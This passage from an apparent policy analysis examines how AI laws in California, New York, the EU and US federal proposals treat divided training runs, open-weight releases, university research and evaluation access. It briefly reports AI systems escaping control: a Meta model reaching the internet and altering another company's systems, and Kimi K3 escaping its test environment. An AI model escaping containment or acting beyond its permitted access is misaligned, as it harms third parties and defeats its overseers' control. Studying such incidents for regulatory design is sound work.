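In the worked example, this would cover both affiliates, both partners, and the stranger who added 4×10^25. It would not cover the graduate student, and the company that published the open base would have no obligations for what the stranger did without its knowledge. Distillation would need its own rule, because a student model with new weights contains none of its teacher's weights.

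The safe harbor uses a fixed amount, while the Commission prefers a share of the original compute because fine-tuning on the same data takes more compute for a larger model, which makes a fixed amount harder on companies that work with large models. That is a drawback, but a fixed amount leaves a smaller gap just above the threshold. If a base model took slightly under 10^26 operations, a one-third test would let an independent company bring the total to about 1.33×10^26 with neither company covered. The fixed amount would lower that ceiling to about 1.1×10^26. It would also be more reliable to apply, because a company knows its own compute better than someone else's.

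Companies that modify a model would still need to know roughly how much compute was used to train the original, at least when they plan to add 10^25 operations or more. The law would have to require developers of large base models to publish an estimate or give one to these companies on request. Some developers treat this figure as a trade secret, but a range, such as "between 5×10^25 and 10^26", would usually be enough and would reveal less.

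The rule would also burden honest partnerships. Two companies that share a project for ordinary reasons, such as one having the chips and the other the data, would need a lawyer to determine whether they had divided the work "by agreement". A base developer might also hesitate to help customers adapt its model if it could be held responsible for the result. The rule could reduce these problems by covering only agreements to train a particular model, and excluding ordinary technical support and the sale of computing time.

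The integration test would also make it harder for companies to predict whether the laws cover them. A company planning a run of 5×10^25 operations on its own can be sure today that it is outside the American laws. Under the test, it would have to check where its starting weights came from and what its partners intend to do next. California's reviewers must favor definitions that companies can apply before training begins, which would be harder with this test.

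The last difficulty is detecting the runs. A company that trains a base with 7×10^25 operations files nothing in any of the three states, so a regulator that later finds the finished model may have no record of the first stage. One solution is to require a short notice for any run above 3×10^25 operations. This would place a small burden on companies that never come near the threshold, but it would let regulators see the few divided runs.

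## Exemptions for open-weight models

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can copy them and pass them on. In securities law, free resale would normally end the exemption for a private sale, because the sale counts as private only while the buyers keep what they bought. Some AI rules instead make free redistribution the condition for exemption.

| Design | What an open release avoids | Condition | What ends the relief |
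|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Technical documentation, information for firms building on the model, an EU representative | Free and open-source license; public weights, architecture and usage information; no charge for the model | Systemic risk |
| State laws and the FRONTIER Act bill | Nothing | No exemption | No exemption |
| White House testing framework, August 2026 | Government testing for up to 30 days before release | Open weights; no other condition reported | Possibly a jump in capability, with no published trigger |
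| US export rule, January 2025 | A license to send weights abroad | Weights published with no limits on further sharing | Nothing, but the government withdrew the whole rule in May 2025 |

### The European relief

Article 53(2) of the EU AI Act exempts open-source providers from keeping technical documentation and from giving information about their models to the firms that build on them. Article 54(6) exempts open-source providers based outside the EU from appointing a representative inside it. All of these providers must still adopt a copyright policy and summarize their training data, because published weights reveal little about that data.

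The rationale for the exemption resembles the reasoning in *Ralston Purina*, where the Supreme Court asked whether buyers already had access to the kind of information that registration would produce. A firm that has a model's weights, architecture and instructions can examine the model. But even an expert can't identify a dangerous ability by inspecting the weights, so the argument supports exemptions from documentation better than exemptions from safety testing. The Act takes account of this by not exempting models that pose systemic risk.

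Whether a model counts as open source depends on its license. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, anyone must be free to use, modify and share the model without paying. The license may require users to credit the author and to release modified versions on the same terms. It cannot limit use to research, forbid commercial use, or require very large users to obtain a separate license. The guidelines allow some proportionate safety terms that bar especially dangerous uses.

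The provider also can't make money from access to the model. It may sell optional support or a premium version if the free version remains fully usable. It loses the relief if it makes paid support compulsory, offers the model only through a paid website, or demands users' personal data in return for access. So a startup that publishes its weights under a permissive license can sell optional hosting and keep the relief, but not if it gives the weights to academics and charges companies for them.

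These conditions target "open-washing", marketing a model as open source while withholding the freedoms or information the term implies. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has long objected to Meta's use of the term for its Llama models. The Llama 3.1 license requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission, which would disqualify the model under the guidelines. The largest version would not qualify anyway because Meta trained it with about 3.8×10^25 operations, nearly four times the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

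Some researchers think a test based on licenses is too easy to pass. *Rethinking Open Source Generative AI* (Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, 2024) surveyed more than 45 systems and found that many "open source" models were open-weight at best, with little published about their training data. It warned against judging openness by a single feature such as the license. The Act requires more than a license, but a provider can still qualify for the exemption without releasing its training data.

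A model can also lose the relief after its weights are public, because the Commission can designate it as a systemic risk at any time. Its provider would then have to assess and reduce risks in copies that it doesn't control. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to simplify the Act left both articles unchanged.

### Publication as deployment

Publishing weights counts as deployment in California, New York and Illinois, so an open-weight developer above the thresholds has the same duties as a closed one. The largest older open models are below those thresholds. Llama 3.1, for example, used well under half of the 10^26 operations that would make it a frontier model.

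The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, takes the same approach. If a company sells access to a frontier model and later publishes its weights, the release is one of the bill's examples of a substantial modification, but only if it "necessitates" a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department would have 180 days after enactment to write the criteria. It would be sensible to treat every first release of frontier weights as meeting them, since customers who could previously only send questions to the model could then retrain it.

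The bill requires the transparency report "before, or concurrently with" deployment. A company could therefore post the report and the weights at the same time. This is tolerable for a closed model, because a regulator who finds something alarming in the report can still ask the company to suspend access. But people may already have downloaded an open model's weights by the time anyone reads the report.

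Two clauses in the bill also conflict on whether existing open models set a baseline for risk. Help with a weapon counts toward catastrophic risk only if it is "not publicly available", so a developer could argue that an older open model already provides it. But another clause excludes public information only if it comes from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose model), so under that clause the developer could not rely on the older model. Congress should choose one rule, because the case for releasing a new open model often depends on what people can already download.

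### The White House exemption

On August 4, 2026, White House officials briefed AI companies on the testing framework called for by the June executive order. Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before release. Ramkumar (2026) reported in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that the framework covers only closed, proprietary US models with state-of-the-art abilities in cybersecurity and hacking.

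Reports differed on whose open models are exempt. Ramkumar described an exemption for models made by US companies, as did *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026). The three anonymous sources in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) mentioned no limit by country. According to *硅谷被告知，中国开放权重模型将无需接受美方安全测试* (2026), by the Chinese news site Guancha, Bloomberg reported that officials had told Silicon Valley companies that Chinese open-weight models would not need testing either.

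These accounts are compatible. If the framework covers only closed American models, it excludes every open-weight model, whoever made it, as well as closed Chinese models. The exemption therefore appears to extend to Chinese open models, though this is based on anonymous accounts. The White House has not released the text, which CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported was still secret after the August meeting.

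The White House's exclusion of American open-weight models from AI review is a scope limit, since nobody has reported any condition that an open-weight developer must meet. It may not be permanent. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), relaying American press reports, said that open models might face review later if their abilities jumped. Without a published trigger, developers can't plan for that review, and outsiders can't tell whether a model has met the trigger.

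An exemption can be valuable even when the program is voluntary. Industry executives told Ramkumar that skipping the review without one would be risky, particularly if a safety problem came to light afterwards. But the exemption may also put open-weight developers at a disadvantage. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that companies working with open weights didn't know whether they could choose to submit a model. Some feared that customers would prefer closed models that the government had in effect approved. Allowing open-weight developers to opt in would address this complaint without requiring anything of the others.

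The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on September 29, added a different kind of promise. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment
- an internal team that checks those controls
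- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board of directors

The reported terms make no exception for open weights, and the signatories include Meta and Nvidia, which both release open models. Meta's promise therefore appears to cover its frontier models whether or not it publishes their weights.

But the Accord did not end the August exemption. Its commitments are voluntary, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as telling the companies to police themselves. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, the Chinese developers whose open models Nolan says worry Washington most, did not sign. The signatories have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 and set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor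 model safety’*. An audit confirming that a company's controls work does not test whether a particular model is safe to publish. The control standards could fill that gap by specifying what a company must check before it publishes weights.

### The "published" exclusion in export law

In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that required a license to export the weights of closed models to most countries if the models were trained with more than 10^26 operations. The rule did not cover "published" weights, those available to the public with no limits on further sharing. The department judged that the economic and social benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being. It also excluded closed models weaker than the best open one, reasoning that an adversary would have no reason to steal them.

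The second exclusion was clever because it moved the threshold as open models improved, without an official having to update a number. The first had an awkward result, because a company with a closed model trained with 2×10^26 operations would have needed a license to send the weights to one research partner in India, but not to post them for the whole world.

The rule never took full effect. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the department announced it would withdraw the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. But the exclusion is older and broader than the rule, since US export regulations generally don't cover published software and technology.

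The regulations make exceptions to this principle. Ready-to-print files for making guns remain controlled even after someone posts them online. People who publish source code for non-standard encryption must email the government its web address. This is in effect a notice filing for publication, and a similar requirement for open weights would impose little burden.

In June 2026, the Commerce Department brought back export controls on frontier AI, imposing them on Anthropic. According to the Center for American Progress, a think tank, OpenAI limited its preview of GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners two weeks later at the government's request. Both interventions concerned closed models. If either company had already published its weights, the general exclusion would probably have put the weights beyond export law, and in any case people would have had copies.

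### How far open models trail closed ones

An exemption for open-weight models is less risky if they are far behind the leading models. In August, Dahlkamp and colleagues reported that open models did not yet have the same abilities as the top American models, though Nolan wrote that new releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot repeatedly came close.

The White House framework tests hacking ability. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported that a British government institute had estimated the best open models to be four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking.

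If that gap holds, hacking abilities that were new in closed models in August 2026 will appear in models anyone can download between about December 2026 and March 2027. This lag offers some support for the White House's priorities, because testing closed models first shows the government what is coming and gives defenders several months to fix the weaknesses those models can find. But the lag also means that today's exemption covers open models roughly as capable as the closed models that seemed to need testing a few months earlier. An open model can also pose more risk than an equally capable closed one, because no company is watching how people use it.

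### The case for exempting open models

In July 2026 Microsoft organized an open letter supporting open-weight models. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories, including Nvidia, Amazon and, later, OpenAI. Microsoft (2026) argued that open weights increase competition and give users more control over the technology they rely on. It compared them to open-source software, which gave American engineers a shared base to build on.

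Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that open systems are not inherently less secure than closed ones. It warns that domestic rules penalizing open models would favor closed systems and leave other countries to lead in open ones. Nvidia's new industry alliance goes further, calling open models "defensive assets". In July, for example, Hugging Face could analyze an intrusion only with an open model.

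These are strong reasons to want open models, but they don't show that a developer should be able to publish a very capable one without testing it. The competition argument applies most clearly to small developers, for whom a month's delay and a team of testers would be a real burden. It applies less to companies that can afford to train frontier models, because they can probably afford to test them too.

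In *Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap. It's a national security masterstroke* (Washington Examiner, 2026), independent researcher Burak Oktenli defended the exemption. The developer of a closed model controls that model and when customers get access to it, so the government can test the product that people will use. Users soon turn an open model into thousands of variants by retraining it or connecting it to other tools. Oktenli thinks a test of the original could be out of date within days and give users false confidence. He would instead test high-risk systems where they operate, with their actual tools, permissions and network access.

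Oktenli is right that one test can't show that every variant is safe. But the variants start with the original's abilities, so a test of the original still gives a minimum for what they can do. Testing a system where it is used also depends on the operator's cooperation, which a regulator might get from a hospital running an AI agent but would not get from a criminal gang running the same model.

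### The case against

In August, Mark MacCarthy, a technology policy scholar at Georgetown University, argued in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026) that the reasons for testing closed models apply equally to open ones. He gave the example of Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which reached the internet through a contractor's mistake during a cybersecurity test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy saw no sense in excusing the newer model from testing because of how Meta chose to distribute it. He also cited researchers' reports that Kimi K3, an open Chinese model, had escaped its test environment, though it did not break into anyone else's systems.

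Defenders of the exemption often reply that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them. MacCarthy answers that users can also defeat a closed model's safeguards, by fine-tuning or distilling the model. That is true, but it understates how much more control a company keeps over a closed model. A company that lets customers fine-tune a closed model through its own service can refuse a suspicious request or close the customer's account, and it can do neither once it has released the weights.

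MacCarthy also recounts how Andrew Yoon, of the nonprofit CivAI, asked a Chinese open model without guardrails how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and the model answered. This confirms that removing the guardrails works, but the danger is hard to judge without knowing whether the answer was correct and went beyond what a textbook contains.

According to Guancha, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for mandatory government testing of both open and closed models. Guancha described the exemption as a setback for him. Anthropic did not sign the letter. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that a company's source of revenue helps predict its position. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it would benefit from regulatory burdens on free competitors. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, so it benefits when more companies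 run their own models.

The exemption may also reward developers for choosing the type of release that is harder to control. A company whose model qualifies for the full 30-day review is expected to wait a month before selling access, but can publish the weights at once. That month is between a seventh and a quarter of the lead in hacking that the British institute found closed models to have. A leading laboratory is unlikely to give away its most valuable product to save a month. The incentive matters more for companies such as Meta, which release some models openly and keep others closed, and might decide late in development which to do.

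### Testing before publication

Publishing weights is like selling securities that buyers can resell freely and immediately, without even the 40-day restricted period of Regulation S. Any testing meant to prevent harm therefore has to be finished before publication.

A useful test would attack the model as its future users might. OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, fine-tuning the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. Even after this training, it did worse than OpenAI's closed o3 model, which the company considered below its own threshold for high risk. The researchers also found that it might be slightly, but not substantially, more capable in biology than existing open models.

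This method largely answers Oktenli's objection, because it tests a deliberately dangerous variant as well as the original. But better training data or software tools may let someone get more capability from the same weights a year later, so the developer should leave a margin between the test result and the level it considers unacceptable.

A law could require large developers to run such a test and send the results to a regulator 30 days before publishing frontier weights. The regulator would not need the power to approve releases. If the results were alarming, it could ask the developer to wait or ask a court to block the release. A duty to notify would be easier to defend under the First Amendment than a licensing system, and would fit better with the June order, which rejected mandatory licensing. But a developer that refused to wait could publish on day 31 unless a court had stopped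 it.

### Staged release

Another approach is to widen access in steps. *Beyond the Binary*, a February 2026 proposal for tiered release, would base a model's degree of openness on a rigorous risk assessment. It also found that developers and governments had no common standard for deciding when to release an advanced model openly.

OpenAI tried a simple version of staged release in 2019, when it published progressively larger GPT-2 models over nine months. The steps worked because OpenAI withheld the larger models' weights until it was ready to release them. A developer today could first offer a model through its own service, then give the weights to selected researchers, and finally publish them.

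The first step is the safest, because the developer can watch for misuse and withdraw access. Sharing weights with selected recipients is much harder to control. In February 2023 Meta offered the original LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about two weeks someone had posted the weights online. The release resembled a private placement whose buyers could resell unnoticed, and a single leak was enough to make the weights public.

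A period of closed access also differs from Rule 144's holding period, where the wait itself is evidence that an investor isn't a conduit. A model that is available only through a company's service for six months is no safer at the end unless people have been testing it. A staged release should therefore depend on completing specific tests, with the waiting period as a minimum.

### An exemption with a ceiling

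Oktenli concludes that capability should trigger scrutiny. If so, an exemption based only on whether weights are public uses the wrong criterion. A more consistent rule would exempt open models up to some level of dangerous capability and require testing above it. The EU does something similar, using training compute as a rough substitute for capability.

The ceiling could follow the best open model already available, much as the 2025 export rule excluded closed models weaker than the best open one. That would be one way to apply the test of marginal risk.

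A ceiling that rises with the best existing model can be exploited in small steps, though. Suppose the law exempts any open model that scores no more than 5% above the best existing one on a test of hacking ability. Ten developers then publish models in turn, each scoring 5% higher than the last. The tenth scores about 63% above the starting point, yet none exceeded the limit. Nobody needs to have planned this, which makes it harder to catch than a company splitting a securities offering to stay under a limit. The regulator could prevent it by comparing every model with the last one it had tested, so that the small increases count together toward the limit.

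A ceiling also requires a measurement before release to show whether a model exceeds it. Developers could run a short standard test first and do the full adversarial test only if the score comes close to the ceiling. The ceiling would have to be public in at least general terms. Oktenli suggests that the White House publish the categories of ability that concern it while keeping the details of its classified benchmarks secret.

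### Duties on hosts and cloud providers

MacCarthy argues that the US could enforce a ban on dangerous open models through the companies that distribute and run them. Users would normally have to download the weights from a site such as Hugging Face or run the model on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. These companies are all subject to US law. His opponents reply that published weights spread around the world in minutes, so a ban would stop only law-abiding Americans.

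Each side is right about different users. A bank won't run a banned model if its cloud provider forbids it, but a foreign intelligence service can keep a private copy. The model's size also matters. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up about a terabyte of memory, which requires at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Most individuals would need to rent those chips, but someone could distill the model into a version small enough to run on a single chip without a cloud provider.

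A host could more easily enforce a duty before it first lists a model. For a model above the ceiling, the host could refuse to publish the weights until the developer supplied a receipt showing that the regulator had the model's test results, much as a transfer agent refuses to record a sale without proof of an exemption. The host would not have to judge the model itself, and the requirement would also apply to a Chinese developer that wanted to use an American site.

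Policing later copies would be less reliable. Oktenli proposes that developers publish a model's hash, a short code computed from its file, which a host could use to recognize an exact copy. But changing even one weight produces a different hash, so the method would miss every fine-tuned version. Hosts would need another way to identify descendants of a banned model, perhaps by requiring uploaders to name the model they started from. Some uploaders would lie, and foreign sites could ignore the rules.

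### Licenses that bind modifiers

A developer can also attach conditions to the weights. A license might forbid users from removing safeguards and require anyone who passes on a modified version to include the same terms. Such a license is the closest counterpart to the legend on restricted securities.

Its main weakness is enforcement. Meta's terms prohibit military use of Llama, but Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to China's military had built a tool on an early version. Meta said the use was unauthorized, but it had no practical way to stop it. A developer also gains little from suing a modifier who hasn't harmed its business. Telegram's exemption also failed despite signed promises.

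Exemptions can make this worse by discouraging such terms. Under export law, weights count as published only if the public can share them without restriction, so a developer that forbids further sharing could lose the exclusion for published weights. The EU guidelines allow narrow safety terms but leave the developer to judge how restrictive those terms can be before its license no longer counts as open source.

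The FRONTIER Act bill could similarly penalize cautious developers. It defines a critical safety incident to include unauthorized modification of a frontier model's weights, and requires a report within 72 hours of learning about one. A developer whose license forbids removing safeguards would arguably have to report every violation it learns of, while one whose license permits any change would have nothing to report under this clause. Congress could remove this penalty by limiting the clause to weights that the developer has kept private.

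Legislators could also make licenses more useful by publishing a standard set of safety terms and letting developers who adopt them keep every exemption for open models. Breaking those terms could violate the law as well as the license, so that a regulator could act when the developer had no reason to. This would do little against someone who modifies a model anonymously from abroad, but it would give a regulator a case against a company that strips a model's safeguards and sells the result. Current licenses leave the developer to pursue such a company at its own expense.

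## Exemptions for universities, research and evaluation

Legislators who exempt research assume that a model stays with people who have a good reason to use it. They have tried to identify those people by their institution, their purpose or the reason they were given access. New York exempts accredited colleges, and the EU AI Act exempts scientific research. In California and New York, giving an outsider access to a model also doesn't count as deployment if the access is mainly for developing or evaluating it.

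The table applies these clauses to three arrangements involving a frontier model. The results are inferences from the wording of the laws.

| Arrangement | New York's university exemption | EU research exclusions | "Deploy" in California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company pays a campus laboratory to train a model, then builds it into a product | Covers the university's research, not the company | End when the product reaches the market | The handover is deployment, unless the company takes the model mainly to develop or test it |
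| A university trains a model and licenses it to a start-up | Probably ends with the license, but only the university then has duties | End when the model reaches the market | The license is deployment by the university |
| A company lets 20,000 outsiders try an unreleased model | Irrelevant | Probably unavailable, because this is testing in real-world conditions | Not deployment if evaluation is the main purpose |

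### New York's university exemption

The final text from the New York State Senate frees a university from every duty in the law, including the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk, "to the extent" that it does academic research on AI models. Securities exemptions are narrower in this respect, because someone who sells securities privately is still liable for fraud.

The words "to the extent" tie the exemption to an activity. A Cornell laboratory studying how models deceive their testers is exempt, but the exemption would not cover a tutoring service that Cornell sold using one of those models. Many partnerships with companies fall between these examples, and the law doesn't define academic research.

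The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 exempted accredited colleges anywhere. The final law exempts only those in New York State, though it applies to any frontier model developed, deployed or operated there. A team at MIT that offered such a model to New Yorkers would therefore have to publish a transparency report, but a team at Columbia that did so as part of academic research would not, even if the two models were equally dangerous.

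Public universities may not need the exemption. The law's duties apply to a "person", and the definition of that word ends with "any other nongovernmental organization", which suggests that it excludes state bodies such as the State University of New York. If so, the law doesn't cover the state university even when it sells access to a model, while Columbia, a private university, has to rely on the exemption.

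The exemption for Empire AI, New York's research computing consortium, is not limited to research. New York State Senate's *New York state empire artificial intelligence research program* (2024) defines the consortium as the nonprofit corporation that builds and runs a state-owned computing institute at the University at Buffalo. From May 2027, another statute, New York State Senate's *Empire AI consortium reports* (2024), requires an annual report listing the institute's private partners and the number of small businesses using its supercomputer. A business that trained a frontier model on that machine would still have a developer's duties. But if the consortium trained the model and gave it to a business, the consortium would be exempt and the business would not have trained the model.

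California has no exemption for universities, but it plans a public computing cluster called CalCompute, preferably within the University of California. If the legislature funds the planning work, a report on who may use the cluster is due by January 1, 2027, according to the text in AGORA.

### The universities' case

Universities can make a reasonable argument about cost, because the revenue test treats them like large technology companies. Columbia and Stanford each take in several billion dollars a year from tuition, grants, medical care and other sources. Without an exemption, either would probably become a large frontier developer as soon as it began training a frontier model. It would owe the full set of duties, including a safety framework and, in New York, a share of the regulator's costs. A laboratory of a dozen people working on a grant might well decide to leave frontier models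 to companies. The public would then lose frontier research by people who have no product to protect and can publish unwelcome results.

The public campaign against New York's bill relied on other arguments. The AI Alliance (2025), a group of technology companies and universities, wrote to legislators in June 2025. It called the duties unworkable for open-source developers, who can't control what others do with their models, and warned that start-ups would lose access to free models. It didn't mention universities' compliance costs.

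The Alliance began running advertisements against the bill that November. In *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged*, Field (2025) put the cost at $17,000 to $25,000 and reported that the ads may have reached more than two million people. The Alliance's members included Cornell and New York University, which the bill already exempted for academic research. Field asked nine member institutions whether they had known about the ads, and none had commented by publication, so their membership doesn't show that they supported the campaign.

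Cameron Miller, a management professor at Syracuse University, came closer to a university's perspective in an amNY opinion article, *AI Research and Investment Face Regulatory Headwinds if RAISE Act Becomes Law*. Miller thought the exemption was too ambiguous to protect partnerships between universities and companies, and that this threatened Empire AI. Miller also warned of delays while models awaited government approval, but the bill had no approval step. The final law exempts Empire AI by name but leaves the ambiguity about other partnerships.

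### How close universities are to the threshold

The main reply to the cost argument is that universities don't train models of this size. In July, Crowell & Moring wrote that only a handful of models from any developer exceeded 10^26 operations.

Empire AI's newest machine, Beta, shows how large the gap is. UBNow's *Empire AI Beta, housed at UB, now fully online* (2026) describes it as the most powerful academic research computer in the country, with more than 300 projects waiting to use it. Beta has 288 Nvidia Blackwell chips, according to Empire AI. If each chip sustained 10^15 operations a second, Beta would need about 11 years to reach 10^26 operations. Renting that much computing at $2 per chip-hour would cost about $56 million, more than the $40 million Beta cost.

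Universities can still train substantial models. In September 2025, two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing center published Apertus, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained on about 15 trillion tokens. By the European Commission's formula, the training took roughly 6.3×10^24 operations, or 6% of the American threshold.

The gap could shrink fairly soon. According to Columbia University's *Empire AI* page, the consortium's next system, Gamma, should be fully operational in the first half of 2028. Beta has 11 times the training capacity of its predecessor. If Gamma brought a similar increase, it could reach 10^26 in about a year, provided nobody else used it.

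Fine-tuning may bring universities under these laws much sooner if courts count the original developer's compute. New York's exemption protects a student whose fine-tuning is part of the university's academic research, but California's law does not. A safe harbor for small additions of compute, as in the integration test for training runs, would solve this problem in both states without anyone having to decide what counts as academic.

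### When a model leaves campus

Suppose a Columbia team trains a frontier model, publishes papers about it and then licenses it to a start-up with ten employees. Licensing a product is hard to call academic research, so Columbia would probably owe a transparency report when it handed the model over. The start-up would have no duties, however many customers it served, because it neither trained the model nor initiated its training.

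New York's legislature had anticipated transfers like this. The first version of the bill and the version passed in June 2025, both published by the New York State Senate, contained a transfer clause. Anyone who received full intellectual property rights in a frontier model, including the right to resell it, became the large developer if the previous owner kept none of those rights. The recipient's size and spending made no difference. The law firm Baker McKenzie presented the clause as a limit on the university exemption, but it applied to transfers by any owner.

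*N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (Axios, December 2025) reported that the governor had proposed replacing the bill with text nearly identical to California's law, which has no transfer clause. New York's final law kept the university exemption but dropped the transfer clause. A change in a model's ownership now only requires a large developer to renew its disclosure statement, so the requirement doesn't apply to the start-up, which isn't a large developer.

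Restoring the old clause would not be enough. Universities usually keep ownership of their researchers' inventions and license them to companies, so Columbia would have retained some rights and the clause would not have applied. A better version would cover anyone who takes control of a frontier model from an exempt developer by purchase or exclusive license.

A company might instead pay a university to train a model for it. If the company supplied the chips and decided what to train, it arguably "initiated the training" and is itself a frontier developer. New York's definition of a person, which includes a group acting in concert, supports that reading. A company that made a general donation and bought the finished model two years later would have a stronger argument that the law does not cover it. The contract would be the best evidence, particularly its terms on who specified the model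 and who owned the weights from the start.

### Europe's test of purpose

The EU Act's two research exclusions are open to companies as well as universities. Article 2(6) excludes models and systems developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or enters service, but not testing in real-world conditions.

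European universities need these exclusions more than American ones, because the EU's rules begin at a much lower level of compute. The Commission's guidelines generally treat a model that can generate language, images or video as a general-purpose model once its training exceeds 10^23 operations. A machine like Beta could perform that many operations in about four days.

Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, read Article 2(6) narrowly. They think it covers models built for science, such as "model organisms", which researchers deliberately give a flaw so they can study it, but not the use of a model to speed up commercial development. They also point out that a system can do useful work while its developer is still improving it, which makes research hard to separate from use.

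"Sole purpose" is a strict test because one commercial aim among several is enough to fail it. If a company pays a laboratory to train a model for a planned product, the model never qualifies under Article 2(6), although Article 2(8) still excludes the development work until the product reaches the market. If a university builds a model only for research and later licenses it to a start-up, the exclusions end when either of them puts the model on the market. That party then has a provider's duties, so the EU avoids New York's gap.

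If a European university publishes a model's weights under a research-only license, the license helps it argue that the model is purely scientific and outside the Act altogether. But the same license would disqualify the model from the Act's relief for open-source models.

### Access for evaluation

The exception for evaluation in California and New York has the sensible aim of letting developers show a model to people who will look for its faults without first publishing its release date and intended uses. It removes only the duty to publish a transparency report. Developers must still report incidents, because that duty doesn't depend on deployment.

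The phrase "primary purpose" is the uncertain part. Companies already put unreleased models, sometimes under code names, on public comparison sites such as LMArena, where visitors vote for the better of two answers. This is real evaluation, but it also lets the public use the model before the company publishes its transparency report. A program in which 20,000 people use a model at work for six months and fill in a monthly survey would look more like a product launch. If each person paid $20 a month, the company would take in $400,000 a month and could still argue that evaluation was the program's primary purpose.

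The exception in New York's 2025 bill didn't contain the word "primary", so a developer with mixed motives would have had a weaker case for using it. It also covered access for evaluating "other frontier models", whereas the final version mentions only the model that the developer is sharing. A company that lends its model to another laboratory to grade answers from that laboratory's model is therefore deploying it, even if the project is a safety test.

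An AI regulator could set fixed limits for evaluation programs, as Rule 144 does for resales. For example, a safe harbor might allow up to 1,000 outside testers for 90 days if the testers pay nothing and the developer has a written plan for using the results. The limits would have to apply to all testing of the same model combined, or a developer could avoid them by starting a new program every 90 days. Larger programs could still qualify case by case.

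Government institutes and independent safety evaluators should not count toward the limit on testers, since a cap might discourage developers from inviting them. New York's new AI office can make rules implementing the law, so it could probably create this safe harbor itself, but California would need a new law.

### The LLaMA leak

A limit on testers offers little protection if they receive the weights, as Meta found with the original LLaMA models. Meta announced the models on February 24, 2023, and let researchers at universities, public bodies and industry laboratories apply for the weights under a noncommercial license. By March 3, someone on the message board 4chan had posted a link to a copy.

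The license restricted transfer, much as a resale restriction does for securities, but it had no equivalent of a transfer agent to enforce it. Meta asked websites to take down some of the material, but this did not retrieve the copies people already had.

LLaMA was far too small to count as a frontier model under today's state laws. Training its largest version, with 65 billion parameters, took about 5.5×10^23 operations, less than 1% of the threshold. If a frontier model leaked in the same way, the developer might not have to report anything. It could describe the original access as evaluation, which isn't deployment. The leak wouldn't be deployment by the developer either, because someone else published the weights. In both California and New York, theft of weights or unauthorized access to them is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury.

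The 2025 New York bill would have dealt with such a leak better. It counted theft, inadvertent release and escape of weights as safety incidents if they provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Both states could go further and require a report within 72 hours of any leak of frontier weights, even if no one has been hurt.

### Freedom to publish as a condition

US export law exempts some research if the researchers are free to publish it. Companies and universities may need a license to share controlled technical information with foreigners, including a foreign student in an American laboratory. But technology and software that result from "fundamental research" are outside the main export regulations if the researchers intend to publish them. The research must be of a kind that scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, and the researchers must not have accepted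 limits on publication for commercial or national security reasons. The policy goes back to a directive President Reagan issued in 1985.

A company that sponsors the research may read a paper in advance to protect a patent application or remove its own confidential data. If it can block publication for other commercial reasons, the university loses the exclusion. The exclusion also doesn't cover controlled technology that the sponsor supplies for the project.

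Working at a university is not a defense by itself. In 2009 a federal court sentenced J. Reece Roth, an emeritus professor at the University of Tennessee, to four years in prison. Roth had shared controlled data from an Air Force drone project with two foreign graduate students.

A publication test would make New York's exemption easier to apply to company-funded laboratories. A regulator could check the funding contract for publication restrictions, as university contract offices already do, instead of deciding whether the work was academic. The test would also give the public something in return for the exemption, since published research can supply some of the information a transparency report would have contained.

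An AI law should not copy the export rule exactly, however. That exemption is based on an intention to publish software as well as findings, so a laboratory could qualify for an AI version by promising to post frontier weights online. An AI law should require that researchers be free to publish their methods and results, but end the exemption before they release the weights, so that any testing duty for open-weight models applies. The exemption should also end when anyone starts using the model commercially. Otherwise a sponsor could let the laboratory publish every finding and take an exclusive license to the weights.

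Some safety research would fail a strict publication test for good reasons. A team that discovers how to make a model design a dangerous pathogen should be able to withhold the details. The law could allow this, either on the team's own initiative or at the regulator's request, as long as the team sends the regulator the full results.

A university could claim the exemption by filing a short notice when training begins, listing the sponsor, the expected compute and the people who will hold the weights. Because so few universities train models near 10^26 operations, a state might receive only one or two notices a year. New York's current law requires no notice, so a university there could train a frontier model without the state knowing about the model.

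## Models used only inside the company

Most duties to disclose information about a model publicly begin when it is released, so a company needs no exemption to keep quiet about a model it uses only internally. This gap matters because developers usually use their strongest models for their own coding and research before giving anyone else access.

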